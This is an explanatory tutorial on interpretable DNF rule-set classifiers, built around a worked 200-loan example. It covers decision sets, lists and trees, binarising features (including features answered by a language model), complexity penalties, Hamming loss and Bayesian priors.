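# Learning DNF rule sets: sparse, low-overlap classifiers that people can inspect

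## What a DNF rule set is and how a person reads one

A DNF rule set is a classifier made of a few if-then rules that a person can read. It sorts cases into a positive class, which contains the cases somebody is looking for (such as borrowers who will not repay or patients with a disease), and a negative class, which contains the rest. Each rule lists some yes/no properties. The classifier predicts the positive class if a case has all the properties listed in at least one rule, and the negative class otherwise. A learning algorithm chooses the rules from past cases with known outcomes.

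DNF stands for disjunctive normal form, which is an "or" of "ands" in logic. *Learning Decision Lists* (Rivest, 1987) gives the standard vocabulary. A yes/no variable and its negation are both literals, a conjunction of literals is a term, and a disjunction of terms is a DNF formula. Work on machine learning mostly uses plainer words. A binary feature is a yes/no property of a case. A condition is a binary feature or its negation as it appears in a rule. A rule is a conjunction of conditions together with the class it predicts, and it fires on a case when all its conditions hold.

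*Boolean Decision Rules via Column Generation* (Dash, Günlük and Wei, 2018) gives a small example in which a credit applicant is high-risk if he or she has fewer than five accounts, or has at least seven accounts and a debt above $1,000. These are two rules, one with a single condition and one with two, and their order doesn't matter. A reader can see in a few seconds that an applicant with five or six accounts is never classified as high-risk, however large the debt, and might well want to ask why.

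### Two rules and 200 loans

An invented data set describes 200 loan applicants by three binary features: L (a late payment on record), D (a debt above $1,000) and N (a recently opened account). Eighty of them defaulted and 120 repaid. The word "default" has two meanings here. Borrowers default when they fail to repay, while a classifier's default prediction is the one it makes when no rule fires.

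| L | D | N | Defaulted | Repaid | Rules that fire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 18 | 2 | L∧D and D∧N |
| yes | yes | no | 27 | 3 | L∧D |
| yes | no | yes | 4 | 6 | none |
| yes | no | no | 6 | 24 | none |
| no | yes | yes | 16 | 4 | D∧N |
| no | yes | no | 5 | 25 | none |
| no | no | yes | 2 | 18 | none |
| no | no | no | 2 | 38 | none |

The last column belongs to the rule set (L ∧ D) ∨ (D ∧ N), where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". In sentences:

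- If the applicant has a late payment and a large debt, predict that the loan will default.
- If the applicant has a large debt and a new account, predict that the loan will default.
- Otherwise, predict repayment.

The "otherwise" line is the default prediction. In a DNF rule set it is always the negative class, so people often leave it out.

A rule's coverage is the set of examples that satisfy it, and its precision is the share of those examples that belong to the class it predicts. L∧D covers 50 applicants, of whom 45 defaulted, so its precision is 90%. D∧N covers 40, of whom 34 defaulted, so its precision is 85%. The overlap is the 20 applicants in the top row, who satisfy both rules. Counting them once, the set flags 50 + 40 − 20 = 70 applicants, of whom 61 defaulted and nine did not. It also misses 19 defaulters, so it makes 28 errors on the 200 applicants. No classifier that uses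 only L, D and N could make fewer errors on these data, because it must give everyone in a row the same prediction, and this set already predicts the majority class in every row.

*Optimizing Sparse Boolean Rule Networks using Mixed Integer Linear Programming* (Pammer, Fürnkranz and Sinnl, 2026) points out that each rule is a sufficient condition for the positive class. A person can therefore confirm that the set flags an applicant by finding one rule that fires, but has to check that every rule fails to confirm that it does not. Checking every rule is quick when there are two but tedious when there are forty.

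### Rule sets that predict several classes

Since all the rules in a DNF rule set predict the same class, two of them can never disagree. Once rules may predict different classes, they can. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, in *Interpretable Decision Sets*, define a decision set as an unordered collection of rules of that more general kind, and it needs two additions before it can classify everything: a default class for cases that no rule covers, and a tie-break for cases that several rules cover. (Names vary. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, use "decision set" for a set of terms plus a default, which with a negative default is just a DNF rule set.)

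The tie-break can add errors that a reader could not foresee from the rules alone. Suppose somebody adds a third rule to the loan example that predicts repayment if there is no late payment. This rule is right for 85 of the 110 people it covers, but it conflicts with D∧N on the 20 applicants who have a large debt, a new account and no late payment. In their experiments, Lakkaraju and colleagues settle such conflicts by using the rule with the highest F1 score, the harmonic mean of a rule's precision and the share of its class that it covers. The new rule scores 0.74 and D∧N scores 0.57, so all 20 applicants get the prediction "repaid". Sixteen of them defaulted, and the total number of errors rises from 28 to 40.

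Lakkaraju and colleagues needed either the default class or the tie-break in 14% to 22% of cases across their datasets. They call this infrequent, but it seems a fair amount for a model whose claimed advantage is that people can read each rule by itself.

Formally, their tie-break applies whenever more than one rule fires. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva, 2025) uses a tie-break only when the firing rules predict different classes, so it distinguishes overlap between rules that agree from overlap between rules that conflict. The rules in a DNF rule set all predict the same class, so overlap between them does not affect the prediction, though it may affect how well a reader understands the reasons for it.

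### Decision lists and decision trees

A decision list uses the same sort of rules but fixes their order. The reader starts at the top, and the first rule that fires decides. This removes any need for a tie-break, at a price that Lakkaraju and colleagues illustrate with a list learned from medical records. Its opening lines are:

1. If the patient has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50, then lung cancer.
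2. Else if the patient is at risk of depression, then depression.
3. Else if the patient's BMI is at least 0.2 (evidently on a rescaled measure) and the patient is at least 60, then diabetes.

The diabetes rule lists two conditions, but it applies only to patients who matched neither earlier line. Its full meaning is therefore: not (respiratory illness and smoker and age at least 50), and not at risk of depression, and BMI at least 0.2, and age at least 60. Anyone who is at least 60 is also at least 50, so the lung cancer line excludes only those patients who both smoke and have a respiratory illness. The reader has to work this out, and each additional line makes that harder.

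The decision set that they learned from the same records has no "else", but its rules still can't always be read independently. One rule predicts lung cancer for smokers of at least 50 with a respiratory illness, and another predicts diabetes for smokers of at least 60 with a BMI of at least 0.2. A 62-year-old smoker with a respiratory illness and a high BMI satisfies both rules, which give conflicting predictions.

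Lists do have something in their favour. Rivest suggests reading a list as a general pattern with exceptions, where the exceptions come first, and for some subjects that is how people think anyway. Lists can also be shorter on the page. This one makes exactly the same predictions as the loan rule set, with three printed conditions in place of four:

1. If there is no large debt, predict repayment.
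2. Else if there is a late payment, predict default.
3. Else if there is a new account, predict default.
4. Else predict repayment.

Someone who reads the late-payment line on its own will take it to be about all 90 applicants with a late payment, of whom 55 (61%) defaulted. In context, it decides only the 50 who also have a large debt (D), of whom 45 (90%) defaulted. The line doesn't state condition D, which raises the default rate from 61% to 90%.

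A DNF rule set becomes a list if its rules are printed in any order, followed by "else negative". Rivest uses such a list in a proof. Converting a list into a DNF rule set may require longer rules. If no rule may have more than k conditions, and k is smaller than the number of features, lists can express every function that DNF formulas can and some that DNF formulas cannot. Lakkaraju and colleagues put no limit on the length of a rule, so they are also correct to state that sets, lists and trees are equally expressive.

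A decision tree tests one feature at a time, and each result determines the next test. For the loans, it might first test for a large debt, then for late payments if the debt is large, then for new accounts if there are no late payments. Rivest notes that any decision tree can be written as a DNF formula with one term for each path that ends in a positive leaf. Here the terms are L∧D and D∧¬L∧N, where ¬ means "not". Siala and colleagues describe a tree as a decision set in which exactly one rule fires on every input, so the rules never overlap and the default prediction is never used.

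A path through a decision tree can include conditions that don't affect the prediction. An applicant with a large debt, a new account and no late payment follows the path D∧¬L∧N, and anyone who reads the path as an explanation will conclude that having no late payment contributed to the bad prediction. But the prediction would have been the same with a late payment. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2022), in *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees*, prove that for some functions the number of redundant conditions on a path can be arbitrarily large relative to the number that matter, even in trees of the smallest possible size. They also find redundant conditions in practice, including in trees that textbooks use as examples. Decision lists can have the same problem. *SAT-Based Rigorous Explanations for Decision Lists* (2021) converts a tree for (x₁∧x₂)∨(x₃∧x₄) into a list,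 and on one input the rule that fires has four conditions although x₃ and x₄ suffice. In the DNF version, the rule that fires is x₃∧x₄.

These comparisons don't make one structure best for every purpose. Dash and colleagues warn that the usual complexity measures for lists and trees are not directly comparable with those for rule sets, so saying that one type of model is smaller than another often means little.

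### What inspecting a rule set involves

Claims that a model is "interpretable" tend to be vague, as Lipton (2016) argues in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. A more useful question is what a person should be able to do with the rules.

The most basic thing a reader should be able to do with a rule set is predict its output. Lipton calls a model simulatable if a person can step through the whole calculation in reasonable time. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (2017) turns this into a test called forward simulation, in which people see an input and an explanation and must give the model's output, even if it is wrong. For example, three applicants with a late payment, a large debt and no new account repaid their loans, but the right answer for them on this test is still "default". *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and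 colleagues, 2019) uses such a task with decision sets. It also uses verification, which sounds easier and asks people to check whether a given recommendation agrees with the rules.

A person should also be able to name the reason for a prediction. Ordyniak and colleagues define a reason as a set of features such that every case with the same values on them gets the same prediction. For a flagged applicant, the features in any rule that fires are a reason. For an unflagged applicant, the reason must include at least one unmet condition from each rule. Not having a large debt is enough, because both rules require one. If an unflagged applicant does have a large debt, the reason is that they have no late payment and no new account.

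It matters which class the rules describe. *TED* (2018) uses two rules, each with three conditions, to describe the good payers among about 10,000 applicants for home-equity credit, and no applicant can satisfy both. A lender using rules like these has no rule to show the applicants it rejects. *Consumer-Driven Explanations for Machine Learning Decisions* (2020) uses the same data and a rule set for approvals that predicts repayment with 71% accuracy. It derives the reasons for refusal from the conditions an applicant fails. High debt fails both rules, so it is enough for refusal by itself. Medium debt leads to refusal only in combination with another failed condition. If an applicant fails several of these other conditions, the explanation by convention gives only the first, so the applicant may have other problems that it leaves out.

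The next task is to predict the effect of a change. Lage and colleagues change one input and ask whether the recommendation would still be correct. *Towards A Rigorous Science* also includes a harder version, in which people must find a change that produces a desired output. In the loan example, an applicant with a late payment and a large debt but no new account would no longer be flagged if either the late payment or the debt were removed. For an applicant with all three features, removing the late payment has no effect because D∧N still fires, which a person who stopped reading at the first rule that fired would miss. Only paying down the debt would remove the flag.

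On large models, these questions are hard even for a computer. Ordyniak and colleagues show that an algorithm can find, in polynomial time, the smallest change that flips a decision tree's answer. For decision sets and lists, the problem is NP-hard (no known method solves every case efficiently), even if all the rules are short. But the running time grows steeply only with the number of rules, which is a decent argument for having few.

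Last, a person who can read the rules can spot one that is wrong. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues, describes a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. A rule learner concluded that asthma lowers the risk. The pattern was real, because asthmatics with pneumonia usually went straight to intensive care, which lowered their risk of death. But it would have been dangerous to use the rule to decide whom to send home, and more test data from the same hospitals would only have confirmed the pattern. People caught the problem because they could read the rule. The project's neural networks were more accurate, but the team decided against them, mainly because no one could tell what similar patterns they had learned.

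Logistic regression also allows such repairs, since the same error appeared there as a visible weight that the team could change. Repairs are particularly simple in a DNF rule set, though. Deleting D∧N from the loan example changes the prediction only for the 20 applicants whom no other rule covers, whereas when a line is deleted from a list, the lines below it determine the predictions for its cases.

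Lipton denies that rule-based systems are inherently interpretable, and thinks an unwieldy rule list can be less transparent than a compact neural network. He also requires each input to be understandable by itself, which he calls decomposability. Heavily engineered or anonymous features don't meet this requirement. A doctor could object to the asthma rule because doctors know what "asthma" means.

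## Turning raw data into binary features

The loan example starts from yes/no columns, but lenders' files contain dollar amounts, dates, categories and free text. Most rule learners need these converted into binary features first. The finished rules can only use those features, so a badly placed threshold or a vague feature limits how good the rules can be.

### From a column to a list of features

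Categorical columns are easy to convert. Dash and colleagues create one feature for each category and another for its negation. If the lender also records whether an applicant rents, has a mortgage or owns a home outright, that column becomes three features and their three negations. A rule can only join its conditions with "and", so without the negations, "does not rent" would take two rules, one for each of the other categories.

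There are two common methods for numeric data. One cuts the range into intervals and treats each interval as a category. The other compares the number with a series of thresholds, and each threshold t gives the feature "above t" and its negation, "at most t". Dash and colleagues use thresholds at the sample deciles, the nine values that split the data into ten groups of equal size.

Feature D in the loan example (debt above $1,000) could have come from a column like this one. The amounts are invented, but the totals match the earlier table.

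| Debt | Applicants | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| up to $100 | 20 | 2 |
| $100 to $250 | 20 | 3 |
| $250 to $450 | 20 | 2 |
| $450 to $700 | 20 | 3 |
| $700 to $1,000 | 20 | 4 |
| $1,000 to $1,400 | 20 | 12 |
| $1,400 to $2,000 | 20 | 13 |
| $2,000 to $3,000 | 20 | 14 |
| $3,000 to $5,000 | 20 | 13 |
| above $5,000 | 20 | 14 |

The nine thresholds give nine features, or 18 with their negations. D is the feature for the middle threshold. Housing adds six, and L (a late payment) and N (a new account) add two each, for a total of 28 yes/no columns. Some published feature counts leave out the negations, so they are awkward to compare.

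Intervals would give a similar number of features here, ten plus their ten negations. "Debt above $1,000" is a single condition with thresholds, but with intervals it takes five rules, or one rule with five negated conditions that exclude the five lowest groups. Intervals are better for ranges such as "between $1,000 and $1,400", which takes two threshold conditions. Thresholds give shorter rules when risk mostly rises or falls with the amount, as it does here.

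Supervised discretisation uses the outcomes, which deciles ignore, to decide where to cut. *Optimal multiple intervals discretization of continuous attributes for supervised learning* (Zighed, Rakotomalala and Feschet, 1997) describes one such method, Fusinter. It starts with a cut at every border point, a place between two neighbouring values whose examples do not all belong to the same class. It then merges neighbouring intervals as long as this improves a score that favours intervals with mostly one class and penalises having too many intervals. In the debt column, the default rate barely changes within either half, so Fusinter might well keep a single cut near $1,000.

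Fusinter cannot restore a cut once it has removed it, so it can miss the best partition. In tests on simulated waveforms, it found the best partition in only 29 of 231 trials. However, the best partitions were not significantly more accurate on new data at the 5% level.

A bigger worry, which Zighed and colleagues also raise, is that discretisation can hide relations between variables. Fusinter processes one column at a time. Suppose a debt above $3,000 were a bad sign for applicants with a new account and a good sign for the rest, and the two effects cancelled out. The overall default rate would then not change at $3,000, so Fusinter would have no basis for a cut there. Deciles would keep that threshold, though only by chance.

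Pammer and colleagues use Fusinter and then create one binary feature per interval or category. This gives between 17 and 116 features on nine benchmark datasets, and 130 on Adult, a census dataset of more than 48,000 people. They got similar results when they ran rule and tree learners on the original columns, but most of the nine datasets contain only categories, so Fusinter could not have worsened the results much.

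### How many thresholds to use

If all 200 debts differ, there are 199 possible thresholds instead of nine. A rule can pick out 55 different ranges of debt (including "any debt") with nine thresholds, and 20,100 with 199. With a second numeric column that has as many distinct values, the number of combinations of ranges is about 3,000 with nine thresholds per column and 404 million with 199.

The clearest measurements of this trade-off come from work on decision trees, where the same choice arises. *Optimal Classification Trees for Continuous Feature Data Using Dynamic Programming with Branch-and-Bound* (2025) compares depth-three trees that use ten quantiles per column with trees that can split at any threshold. On Bean, a dataset with 16 numeric columns, ten quantiles gave 160 binary features and 84.6% accuracy. Allowing any threshold raised accuracy to 86.8%, but creating a binary feature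 for each one would have required 211,343 features. On a smaller dataset, Bank, the gain was half a percentage point.

*Scaling Optimal Classification Trees via Adaptive Feature and Sample Reduction* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller changes. Going from 5 to 20 quantile bins raised test accuracy by an average of about half a percentage point across five datasets. Going from 5 to 100 bins multiplied the number of features by five.

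Threshold guessing tries to keep only the useful thresholds by fitting a large ensemble of trees and keeping the cuts that the ensemble uses. In *Near Optimal Decision Trees in a SPLIT Second* (2025), this reduced 3,000 to 5,000 features to between 40 and 60 on samples of 2,000 cases, and the tree learner ran orders of magnitude faster. On the Bean dataset, however, guessed thresholds reached only 79.9%, well below plain quantiles.

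Fixing the cuts in advance can have a much larger effect on rule learners. *Efficient learning of large sets of locally optimal classification rules* (2023) reports that RIPPER, a classic rule learner that normally picks its own thresholds, lost accuracy on most datasets when it was given Fusinter's intervals instead. In RIPPER's faster setting, accuracy fell from 93% to 72% on one set of gas-sensor readings. The learner of Dash and colleagues had mixed results, gaining 2.4 points on Adult and losing 4.4 on a mushroom dataset.

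In the loan example, a coarser grid loses a boundary. Using five groups instead of ten would leave thresholds at $250, $700, $1,400 and $3,000, with none at $1,000, where defaults jump. A single rule that flags debts above $1,000 makes 48 errors on the 200 applicants. The best remaining threshold, $1,400, gives 52 errors, and $700 gives 60. The coarser rule would also mislead readers about where the risk begins.

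Fine grids also create a problem for readers because they produce near-duplicate rules. "Late payment and debt above $1,000" and "late payment and debt above $1,400" can differ only on the 20 applicants whose debts fall between those amounts. With a threshold between every two neighbouring debts, adjacent versions of a rule differ on one person at most. The version the learner picks may then depend on that one person, and a new sample could easily lead to another, so readers shouldn't put much weight on the exact number. Coarse thresholds hide these alternatives without providing any more evidence for the one that remains. *ArborEnum* (2026) objects to coarse thresholds for this reason when the aim is to describe all the good models instead of finding one.

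Thresholds from data also tend to be awkward numbers. *BoolXLLM* (2026) gives the example of "age > 36.33" and uses a language model to propose rounder cuts, such as 35, based on the columns' names, descriptions and units and on what the classifier should predict. A person can also round the cuts by hand, and should then count how many cases move across the threshold. Moving a cut from 36.33 to 35 is harmless if few people's ages fall in between.

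### What one threshold implies about another

Anyone above 50 is also above 40, but this relationship is lost when a program receives "age above 50" and "age above 40" as two unrelated yes/no columns. For nine thresholds on debt, such a program would allow 2⁹ = 512 combinations of answers, although only ten can occur, one for each group in the table.

The missing knowledge leads to three kinds of mistake:

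- In "age above 40 and age above 50", the first condition is redundant, because deleting it changes nothing.
- "Age above 50 and age at most 40" looks like an ordinary rule but can never fire.
- "Late payment and age at most 40" and "large debt and age above 50" seem to overlap, since they share no feature that one requires and the other forbids. In fact no applicant can satisfy both.

A program needs only one implication for each pair of neighbouring thresholds, such as "above $1,400 implies above $1,000". The nine debt thresholds need eight implications, and the rest follow by chaining. For categories, the program needs a statement that exactly one holds. Any later check for redundancy or overlap over all possible inputs needs these relations, so it makes sense to save them when creating the features.

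Missing values can cause problems for negated features. Suppose the lender doesn't know an applicant's debt. If the software records "no" for "debt above $1,000", the negated feature becomes "yes", and the applicant appears to have a debt of at most $1,000. If it records "no" for both, the features are no longer negations of each other. With a separate "debt unknown" feature, rules for small debts can exclude such applicants by also requiring that the debt is known.

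### Features that a language model answers

Free text has no column to cut. The traditional solution is a feature for each word, but single words are poor at capturing things like sarcasm. A newer approach is to write the feature as a question in plain English and have a language model answer it for each text. (In other systems, language models write whole rules.)

Butler, Afolabi and Kozodoi (2026), in *Evolving LLM-Generated Features for Interpretable Classification*, use Claude Haiku 4.5 both to invent the features and to answer them. Their loop works as follows:

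1. The model sees the task, the possible classes and some labelled examples, and proposes ten binary features.
2. It reads each training case and answers yes or no to all ten.
3. A logistic regression learns to predict the class from the answers, and cross-validation measures its accuracy.
4. The model receives the errors, how often each feature is "yes" in each class, and how much accuracy changes without each feature. It keeps the useful features and replaces others.
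5. The new list survives only if it scores better in cross-validation. Otherwise the old one stays, and the model sees the rejected list so that it can avoid repeating it.

They ran 15 rounds on 500 cases from each of three datasets: AG News (news articles on four topics), GoEmotions (online comments with seven emotions) and HELOC (home-equity credit records, which they wrote out as text). The table gives test accuracy in percent, averaged over three splits.

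| Dataset | Word-based features | Ten features, first draft | Ten features, after the loop | Model classifies directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 80.0 | 82.7 | 81.3 | 89.7 |
| GoEmotions | 31.3 | 34.7 | 41.0 | 38.7 |
| HELOC | 62.3 | 65.3 | 69.0 | 50.7 |

The loop helped on two datasets and not on the third. Each test set has only 100 cases, which gives a single split a standard error of four to five points, so the smaller differences may be chance. The poor direct result on HELOC is less likely to be chance, because the model called 77% to 85% of applicants "at risk" although half were not.

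The final classifier here is a logistic regression, but a rule learner could use the same ten columns. The resulting rules would look easy to read. One GoEmotions feature is whether a comment contains a rhetorical question "without interrogative intent", and another is whether it contains negated positive words that indicate sarcasm. A reader can understand both features but cannot see how the model came to label a particular comment sarcastic. Anyone can check "debt above $1,000" by looking up the debt, but readers can check a sarcasm label only against their own opinion.

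A classifier can be accurate even if the model's answers don't match the features' stated meanings. For example, the model might answer "yes" to a feature about sad words because the comment seems sad overall, even if it contains none of those words. That answer would help predict sadness, so the loop would tend to keep the feature, but the condition would no longer have its stated meaning. The model also answers all ten questions in one reply, so one answer may influence another.

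*LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model only during training. A Tsetlin machine learns rule-like conjunctions of words that vote for or against each class. GPT-4o writes artificial texts about narrower themes within each class, and a first Tsetlin machine learns which words go with each theme. When a real text matches a theme, the system adds that theme's words to the text's features. On AG News, this raised accuracy from 88.3% for a plain Tsetlin machine to 93.1%. The 81.3% above isn't comparable because it comes from 500 articles and ten features.

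Since no language model runs at prediction time, a person can trace every step, but the conditions can still mislead. In one example from Gao and colleagues, their system adds "plot" and "twist" to the review "A crazy ride with a twisted ending", so a rule requiring both words fires on a text that contains neither. In another, the system adds "immune" and "suppression" to "There was no evidence of immunosuppression", and the rule that links the sentence to immune evasion fires. They count this as a corrected error, but a reader who looked at the sentence might well disagree.

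### Testing the answers

Butler and colleagues acknowledge that a bad answerer can corrupt otherwise transparent logic, and that the answerer's accuracy needs a separate test. They don't report such a test, though it would not be hard to run.

The most direct way to check a model's answers is to have people answer the same questions on a sample of cases, without seeing the model's answers or the true class. At least two people should label each case, because if they often disagree, the question is too vague. "Yes" and "no" answers should be checked separately. If only 5% of comments are sarcastic, a model that always answers "no" is right 95% of the time but never detects sarcasm. A small sample gives only a rough estimate of accuracy. If 90 of 100 sampled "yes" answers are correct, the true share could plausibly be from 83% to 94%. Errors also accumulate within a rule. If three conditions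 are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right only 86% of the time.

An easier check is to have the same model answer the same questions several times, with the features in a different order, and again after any update to the model. The most important measure is how often the final prediction changes. Repeat runs can expose a bad feature, but they can't show that a feature is good, because stable answers can still be wrong.

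When one feature implies another, we can check the answers without human labels in another way. One HELOC feature requires at most five credit accounts in total, and another requires fewer than 15 satisfactory accounts, so anyone who has the first property must have the second. Ordinary code could never answer "yes" to the first and "no" to the second, but a language model could, and at least one of those answers would be wrong. A program that relies on these relations may therefore draw false conclusions about the model's answers.

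The best way to reduce guesswork is often to define the feature more precisely. For example, "a payment more than 30 days late in the past 12 months" leaves less to interpretation than "recent payment trouble". Butler and colleagues tell the model to propose concrete features and avoid subjective judgement. Once a definition is precise enough, though, a language model may no longer be necessary. All ten of the final HELOC features are comparisons between numbers already in the credit records, so a few lines of code could compute them exactly, and anyone could check the result.

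## Setting the complexity penalty

A learner could keep adding rules as long as they reduce the errors on the training data. On the loan data it would stop at two rules and 28 errors, the minimum for those three features. With a few hundred features, nearly every applicant has a unique combination of feature values, so a long enough rule set can fit the training data without error by giving each defaulter a separate rule, but it would be useless for new applicants. Rule learners therefore add a penalty that grows with the size of the rule set.

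The usual measure of size is complexity, which counts one for each rule plus one for each condition in it. L∧D has complexity 3, and the two-rule set has complexity 6. Learners use this number in two ways:

- A penalised learner minimises errors + λ × complexity. The complexity penalty λ is the number of errors that one more unit of complexity has to save to be worth including.
- A budgeted learner minimises errors among all rule sets with complexity at most C.

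### A price or a limit

The table gives the penalised score of four rule sets for the loans, with the lowest score in each column in bold.

| Rule set | Complexity | Errors | λ = 2 | λ = 6 | λ = 12 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no rules | 0 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | **80** |
| D | 2 | 48 | 52 | 60 | **72** | 88 |
| L∧D | 3 | 40 | 46 | **58** | 76 | 100 |
| L∧D, D∧N | 6 | 28 | **40** | 64 | 100 | 148 |

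The values of λ at which the best rule set changes depend on how many errors each step removes per unit of added complexity. The rule D removes 32 errors for two units, so it is worthwhile if λ is below 16. Adding the condition L to it removes another 8 errors for one unit, which is worthwhile if λ is below 8. Moving to the two-rule set removes 12 more for three units, which is worthwhile if λ is below 4. A complexity budget C selects the same sets. C = 2 gives D, C from 3 to 5 gives L∧D (no set of complexity 4 or 5 makes fewer than 40 errors), and C = 6 gives both rules.

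A penalty ensures that each condition reduces errors enough to justify its inclusion, but the user has to run the learner to find out how long the rule set will be. A budget limits the length in advance, though the last condition added may save only one error. Dash and colleagues chose a budget for their 2018 method. *Interpretable and Fair Boolean Rule Sets via Column Generation* (Lawless, Dash and colleagues, 2023) extends that method and keeps the budget because it gives better control when people have to read the rules.

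They add that a learner can use both a budget and a penalty. This is useful because a budget alone doesn't break ties. With C = 7, the set (L∧D) ∨ (D∧¬L∧N) makes the same predictions as the two-rule set and is also optimal, despite having an extra condition. Adding even a tiny penalty would rule it out.

The effect of a penalty counted in errors also depends on the size of the dataset. With 2,000 applicants in the same proportions, the switches would come at 40, 80 and 160. Pammer and colleagues adjust for this by setting the penalty to 0.06 × √n/√m errors per condition, where n is the number of examples and m the number of features including negations, with no penalty per rule. They tuned the 0.06 once, on six datasets, and used it everywhere. The penalty comes to about 0.35 errors per condition on the loans and about one on the census dataset Adult. That penalty is light, since a condition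 that corrects the prediction for two of the 48,000 people in Adult would stay.

### Sets that no λ selects

Every set in the table is selected for some λ, but this isn't always the case. Suppose the lender decides never to refuse anyone for debt alone, which removes D. The best remaining set of complexity 2 is L, with 60 errors. A budget of 2 selects L, but no λ does, because L beats having no rules only if λ is below 10 and beats L∧D only if λ is above 20. The penalised learner instead switches directly from L∧D to no rules when λ rises past about 13.3.

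No penalty weight selects a rule set that lies above the straight line between a smaller and a larger set on a plot of errors against complexity. *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization* (De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder, 2026) sets out the general theory for engineers who design load-bearing structures. A solution is efficient if no other is at least as good on every objective and better on one. Minimising a weighted sum with positive weights always gives an efficient solution, but if the trade-off curve is not convex, it may miss some efficient solutions whatever the weights. A constraint can reach all of them, because we can set the limit to the wanted solution's exact value on the constrained objective.

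Skipping these rule sets doesn't matter to someone who trades off errors against conditions at a fixed rate, because at any such rate another set scores better. But a lender whose form has room for only one condition misses the best rule set that would fit.

Complexity is a whole number, so a user can trace the full trade-off between accuracy and complexity by solving for each complexity budget in turn. *MOSS* (2025) does this for stability and accuracy, with the size of the rule set fixed. A finite list of limits is enough there too, and a solution found under a strict limit remains valid under a looser one. But each step can be hard. *Knowledge Refinement via Rule Selection* (2019) proves that checking whether a given selection of rules is Pareto-efficient in errors and size is coNP-complete, so no known method does it quickly in every case.

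### Hamming loss

Many learners use the Hamming loss instead of the plain error count. It adds one for each missed positive and, for each negative example, one for every rule that fires on it. The two-rule set misses 19 defaulters. L∧D fires on five applicants who repaid and D∧N on six, so the Hamming loss is 19 + 5 + 6 = 30. The plain error count is 28, because the Hamming loss counts twice the two applicants in the top row of the loan table who repaid but match both rules.

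This loss is easier to optimise because each rule's false alarms add a fixed amount to it. L∧D adds five, whatever other rules are in the set. To count plain errors instead, an integer program (an optimisation over yes/no choices with linear constraints) has to record, for each negative example, whether any chosen rule fires on it. The standard version needs a separate constraint for every pair of a negative example and a candidate rule that fires on it.

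Lawless and colleagues compared the two losses using the same candidate rules. On Adult, solving took an average of 1.9 seconds with Hamming loss and 278.5 seconds with plain errors, and both gave 82.8% test accuracy. On telescope data, the times were 7 and 270 seconds, and using plain errors was 0.2 points more accurate. Many of the slow runs probably hit the 300-second time limit before finding the best set, so the comparison may slightly favor Hamming loss. On data from 299 heart patients, both versions finished in under a second, and plain errors gave 82.6% accuracy against 81.8% for Hamming loss, so there is little reason to use Hamming loss on a dataset that small.

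The substitute can change which rule set scores best. In the loan example, L∧D now scores better than the two-rule set once λ exceeds 3.3, instead of 4. If λ is below 2, the best set is (L∧D) ∨ (D∧¬L∧N), with a Hamming loss of 28, because the extra condition ¬L stops two people from being counted twice. Some users would welcome rules that never overlap, but the extra condition doesn't correct any predictions.

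Lawless and colleagues also prove that minimising Hamming loss can give arbitrarily bad results. Their construction has ten features, 56 positive examples, two negative examples and 56 candidate rules. Each rule fires on a different positive example and both negatives. Using all the rules misclassifies only the two negatives. But every rule adds two to the Hamming loss and removes only one, so the minimiser uses no rules and misses all 56 positives.

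This example shouldn't worry anyone who wants a short rule set. The 56 rules have a total complexity of 336, so a learner that minimizes plain errors would also reject them for any λ above about 0.16. Hamming loss counts a false alarm at most once per rule, so under a limit of K rules, the set with the lowest Hamming loss makes at most K times as many plain errors as the set with the fewest. Lawless and colleagues reduce the risk further by keeping the other rule sets that the solver also finds and choosing the one with the fewest plain errors.

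### Priors and code lengths

*A Bayesian Framework for Learning Rule Sets for Interpretable Classification* (Wang, Rudin and colleagues, 2017) derives a complexity penalty from a prior over rule sets. One of its two models draws the number of rules from a Poisson distribution and the length of each rule from another, then picks features and values at random. This gives every rule set a prior probability, which is tiny for long sets if the user sets small means for the two distributions. The learner maximises log prior + log likelihood, where the likelihood measures how well the predictions fit the known outcomes. This is equivalent to minimising a loss (the negative log likelihood) plus a complexity penalty (the negative log prior).

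Suppose both means are 1 in the loan example. Adding D∧N to L∧D multiplies the prior by 1/2 for having two rules instead of one, 3/10 for a rule with two conditions, 1/3 for the choice of features and 1/4 for the choice of values. The larger set's prior probability is therefore 80 times lower. However, the likelihood of the data is about 17 million times higher under the larger set (with flat priors on how often each prediction is right). In logarithms, each of the 12 errors avoided adds about 1.4 and the factor of 80 subtracts about 4.4, so the prior penalty for this rule is equivalent to roughly three errors. That corresponds to a λ of about 1.

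This arithmetic also helps explain why rule sets stayed within a narrow range of sizes when Lawless and colleagues varied κ, the strength of the prior in Wang and colleagues' other model, from 10⁻³ to 10³. The penalty for adding a rule contains a factor of roughly 1 + κ, so the whole range changes the penalty by a factor of only about 1,000, far less than the factor of 17 million from 200 applicants.

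Priors, however, shorten rule sets. When Wang and colleagues generated data from 20 rules, their method recovered an average of 12, with slightly lower accuracy. A prior also helps the search. A rule that covers very few examples cannot improve the likelihood enough to offset the prior's penalty for adding it, so the learner can discard it in advance.

The minimum description length principle measures the same trade-off in bits. *Seqret* (2025), a method that mines rules from sequences of events, uses the standard two-part form L(M) + L(D|M), the length of the model plus the length of the data given the model. Recording which of the 200 applicants defaulted takes about 194 bits without any rules, 151 given which applicants rule D flags, 141 with L∧D and 117 with the two-rule set, leaving aside a few bits for the default rates. The two-rule set saves 24 bits over L∧D. Under the prior above,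 the extra rule adds only log₂ 80, or 6.3 bits, to the model, so it is worth including.

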